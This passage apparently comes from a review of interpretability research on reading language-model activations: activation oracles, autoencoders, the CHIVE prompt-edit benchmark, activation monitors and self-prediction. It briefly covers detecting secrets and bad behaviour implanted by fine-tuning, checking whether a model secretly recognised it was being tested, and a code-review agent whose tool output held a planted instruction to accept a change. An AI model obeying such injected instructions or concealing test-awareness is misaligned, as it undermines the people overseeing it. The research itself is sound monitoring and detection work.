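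In a third test, the text gave no information about the concept the decoder had to name. The user's message was only "Hi.", and the researchers added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to the message's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did. This is good evidence that the decoder can read activations, but the researchers had put the information there themselves.

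The decoder's explanations of Llama's refusals are harder to judge. Llama's own explanations usually gave the user's safety as the reason, while the decoder's mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active. Huang, Choi and colleagues treat this as independent support. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, and requests to commit crimes would involve the law whatever the reason for the refusal.

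### Secrets in the weights

Activation oracles, which Anthropic described in 2025, are decoders that work without a list of concepts. The researchers add the target model's activations to an early layer of a second model, usually a copy of the target, and ask the second model a question. They train it to answer questions about system prompts it can't read, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after a given activation.

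They tested the oracles on four cases in which fine-tuning had given a model secret knowledge or bad behaviour. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of them. In one of those three, the model gave clues to a secret word but never said it, and the researchers asked the oracle for the word. In the fourth case, prompting the model until it revealed its secret worked better.

These tests support the idea that activations can reveal facts about a particular model. Fine-tuning puts the secret into the model's weights, so a neutral prompt doesn't contain it. In Pochinkov's example, the secret is that the model treats "PDF" as a sport.

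Oracles have weaknesses that a linear probe largely avoids. An oracle may infer from scattered details that, for example, a user is Irish, even if the target model represented only the details. It can also make up a plausible answer. Answering one question takes more compute than producing the activation did, so the compute savings are lost.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that some common tests of decoders don't require activations. The tests ask about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers gave the same models the original text instead of its activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact.

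| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and question, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder fine-tuned to read activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Transplanted activation, no fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.27 |

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that received only this reconstruction did about as well as the fine-tuned decoder on most kinds of fact (0.82 against 0.79 for currencies). So a decoder can succeed by recovering the words and answering from what it learned in its own training. When the decoder had learned facts that the target model hadn't, it often gave those facts as if they came from the target. A correct answer on these tests is therefore no evidence that activations predict more than the text does, though the tests don't rule out that possibility.

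### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares activation tools with a much stronger text reader. It introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers and edits the prompt to measure what causes it.

In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns an integer from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of error. When CHIVE changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the error appeared in just 1 of 30 answers.

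CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a single answer.
3. Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts how many show the behaviour.
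4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation that Opus gives.

The explanation may be wrong, so the test uses only the measured rates. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out cases in between. This gap makes it less likely that a claim is mislabeled by chance, because with 30 answers per prompt, sampling alone gives the difference between two rates a standard deviation of up to 13 points. The false claims are plausible too, because Opus had considered each edit worth testing.

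The predictor in the main test was the newer Claude Opus 4.8. It received the original conversation, a description of the behaviour, its original rate and the proposed edit, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations:

- an activation oracle, which answers the predictor's questions
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activation at each chosen token
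- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active of many component features, with a short label for each

The predictor couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma and includes results from repeating the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

| Information for the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
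|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and two of them made it much worse. More tool calls or more tokens per call didn't help. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering.

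The predictor, Opus, did use the tools. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus initially gave a probability of 0.50 to the claim that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. It lowered this to 0.25 because the autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that write text and models that don't. The added requirement had no effect, so the revision was in the right direction.

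In another case, Gemma filled in the streaming channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus then wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the null result to the tools leaving out the causal link between the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour. The tools' output usually describes both, but the conversation already shows them, so the predictor needs the link. The natural-language autoencoder's output included it explicitly for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the conversation raised AUROC by only 0.001.

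The explanation also accounts for the oracles' success with implanted secrets, where an investigator can look in the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the text. CHIVE, however, finds causes by editing the prompt, so the cause of a behaviour is almost always something in the prompt, and someone reading only the text has a good chance of spotting it.

The study is strong evidence that these tools don't help a capable reader, at least with this kind of question. It is weaker evidence about ordinary probes, since nobody trained a probe on the labelled claims. The activations may also contain the causal link in a form that current tools miss, or a tool may need access to the weights to find it.

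Anthropic uses similar tools to investigate new models before release, often for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model secretly recognised that it was being tested. In a summary for Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most of these investigations don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript.

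Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own. On claims from new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. Without the quality filters, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 respectively. Opus had no training on these claims, so training on the labels could by itself explain that lead.

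### The original computation and close copies of it

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations that produced an answer, or whether activations from a similar run of the same model are enough.

The main task in Oldfield and colleagues' study uses forum posts whose authors ask whether they were in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answers with a single letter. Oldfield and colleagues keep the cases where the answer follows the hint. The monitor must predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, and they find the true label by running the model without it.

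The monitor is a small LoRA correction that switches on only after the model has answered. It can use stored results from every layer and token of the conversation but can't change them. The team trained separate monitors under four conditions, always with labels from the original run:

- **Original:** the monitor gets the computation for the exact conversation.
- **System prompt:** the conversation is the same, but a note before it explains that it is a replay.
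- **Single message:** the words are the same, but they all appear inside one user message.
- **Paraphrase:** another model has reworded the post.

They also tested a simple score from the original run, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. A small difference suggests that the hint may have changed the answer. The table gives AUROC.

| Predictor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
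|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computation was best for all four models, but its lead over the strongest altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. So the monitor needs little information specific to the original run. But this doesn't show that the text is enough, because every monitor still used the target model's own activations. The study doesn't include a comparison with a separate text reader trained on the same labels, which would settle whether the text is enough.

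The larger loss with paraphrases is ambiguous, because rewording a post can change the model's behaviour as well as its activations. Paraphrasing changed the correct label on 13 to 17% of test posts, depending on the model. All predictors did worse on these posts than on the others, even with the original wording, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. Monitors with the original computation did best on these posts for all four models, often by more than on the full test set. The model's decisions on these posts depend on small details of wording, so a general reader should find them hard to predict.

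Monitors for Qwen3-14B also had to predict, from a run without the hint, whether adding the hint would change the model's answer. The monitor trained on original runs again did better than those trained on altered ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on the model having already processed the hint.

In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change, and the tool's output included a planted instruction to accept the change. For Qwen3-14B, the original monitor scored 0.94 and the best altered monitor 0.93, while the answer margin scored only 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer margin scored slightly higher than the original monitor (0.82 against 0.80), but the difference may be due to chance.

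### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. Training such a model to predict its own behaviour should work better than training another model to predict that behaviour from the same examples.

Li, Guo and colleagues found such an advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first published in 2025). They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how two kinds of change affect Qwen's output. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

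| Change to Qwen3-8B's run | Prediction by Qwen3-8B | Prediction by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing internal activations | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Removing a hint from a multiple-choice question | 83.4% | 58.1% |

In a third task, models learned to describe which texts activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77, so a different model could explain the features about as well as the model they came from. Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when its training started from a map between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the advantage in this task seems to come from similar coordinates rather than self-knowledge.

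Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on CHIVE claims, with the same two model families at the same size. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers suggest that such varied claims may require more training data before an advantage appears.

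The hint task may also offer a shortcut. Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by working through the multiple-choice question again and ignoring the hint. Because the correct prediction depends on Qwen's weights, which Llama doesn't have, Qwen would have an advantage even if it couldn't inspect any record of how it reached its first answer. This shortcut is much harder to use on CHIVE claims, where the model would have to simulate many long answers to an edited prompt and estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

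In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged information by training ordinary probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the activations of the model that would answer, and others used those of another model reading the same question. Both kinds were trained on the same labels, which recorded whether the answering model got each question right.

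Over all questions, the best probe on another model's activations usually predicted whether a model was right as well as a probe on its own activations did. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on another model could do well by predicting that model's own success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5%, which was significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths questions, there was still no advantage.

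The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret, because a probe that tracks the other model's success is bound to fail on these questions. Comparing with an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions, avoids this problem. Over all factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did only slightly better than probes on the embedding model, and in maths they did no better.

This difference between facts and maths makes sense because a question's wording can show how obscure a fact is, but not whether a particular model learned it. The difficulty of a maths problem is easier to infer from its text. The advantage of activations on factual questions also grew from the early and middle layers onward, as expected if the model was retrieving the fact from memory while processing the question.
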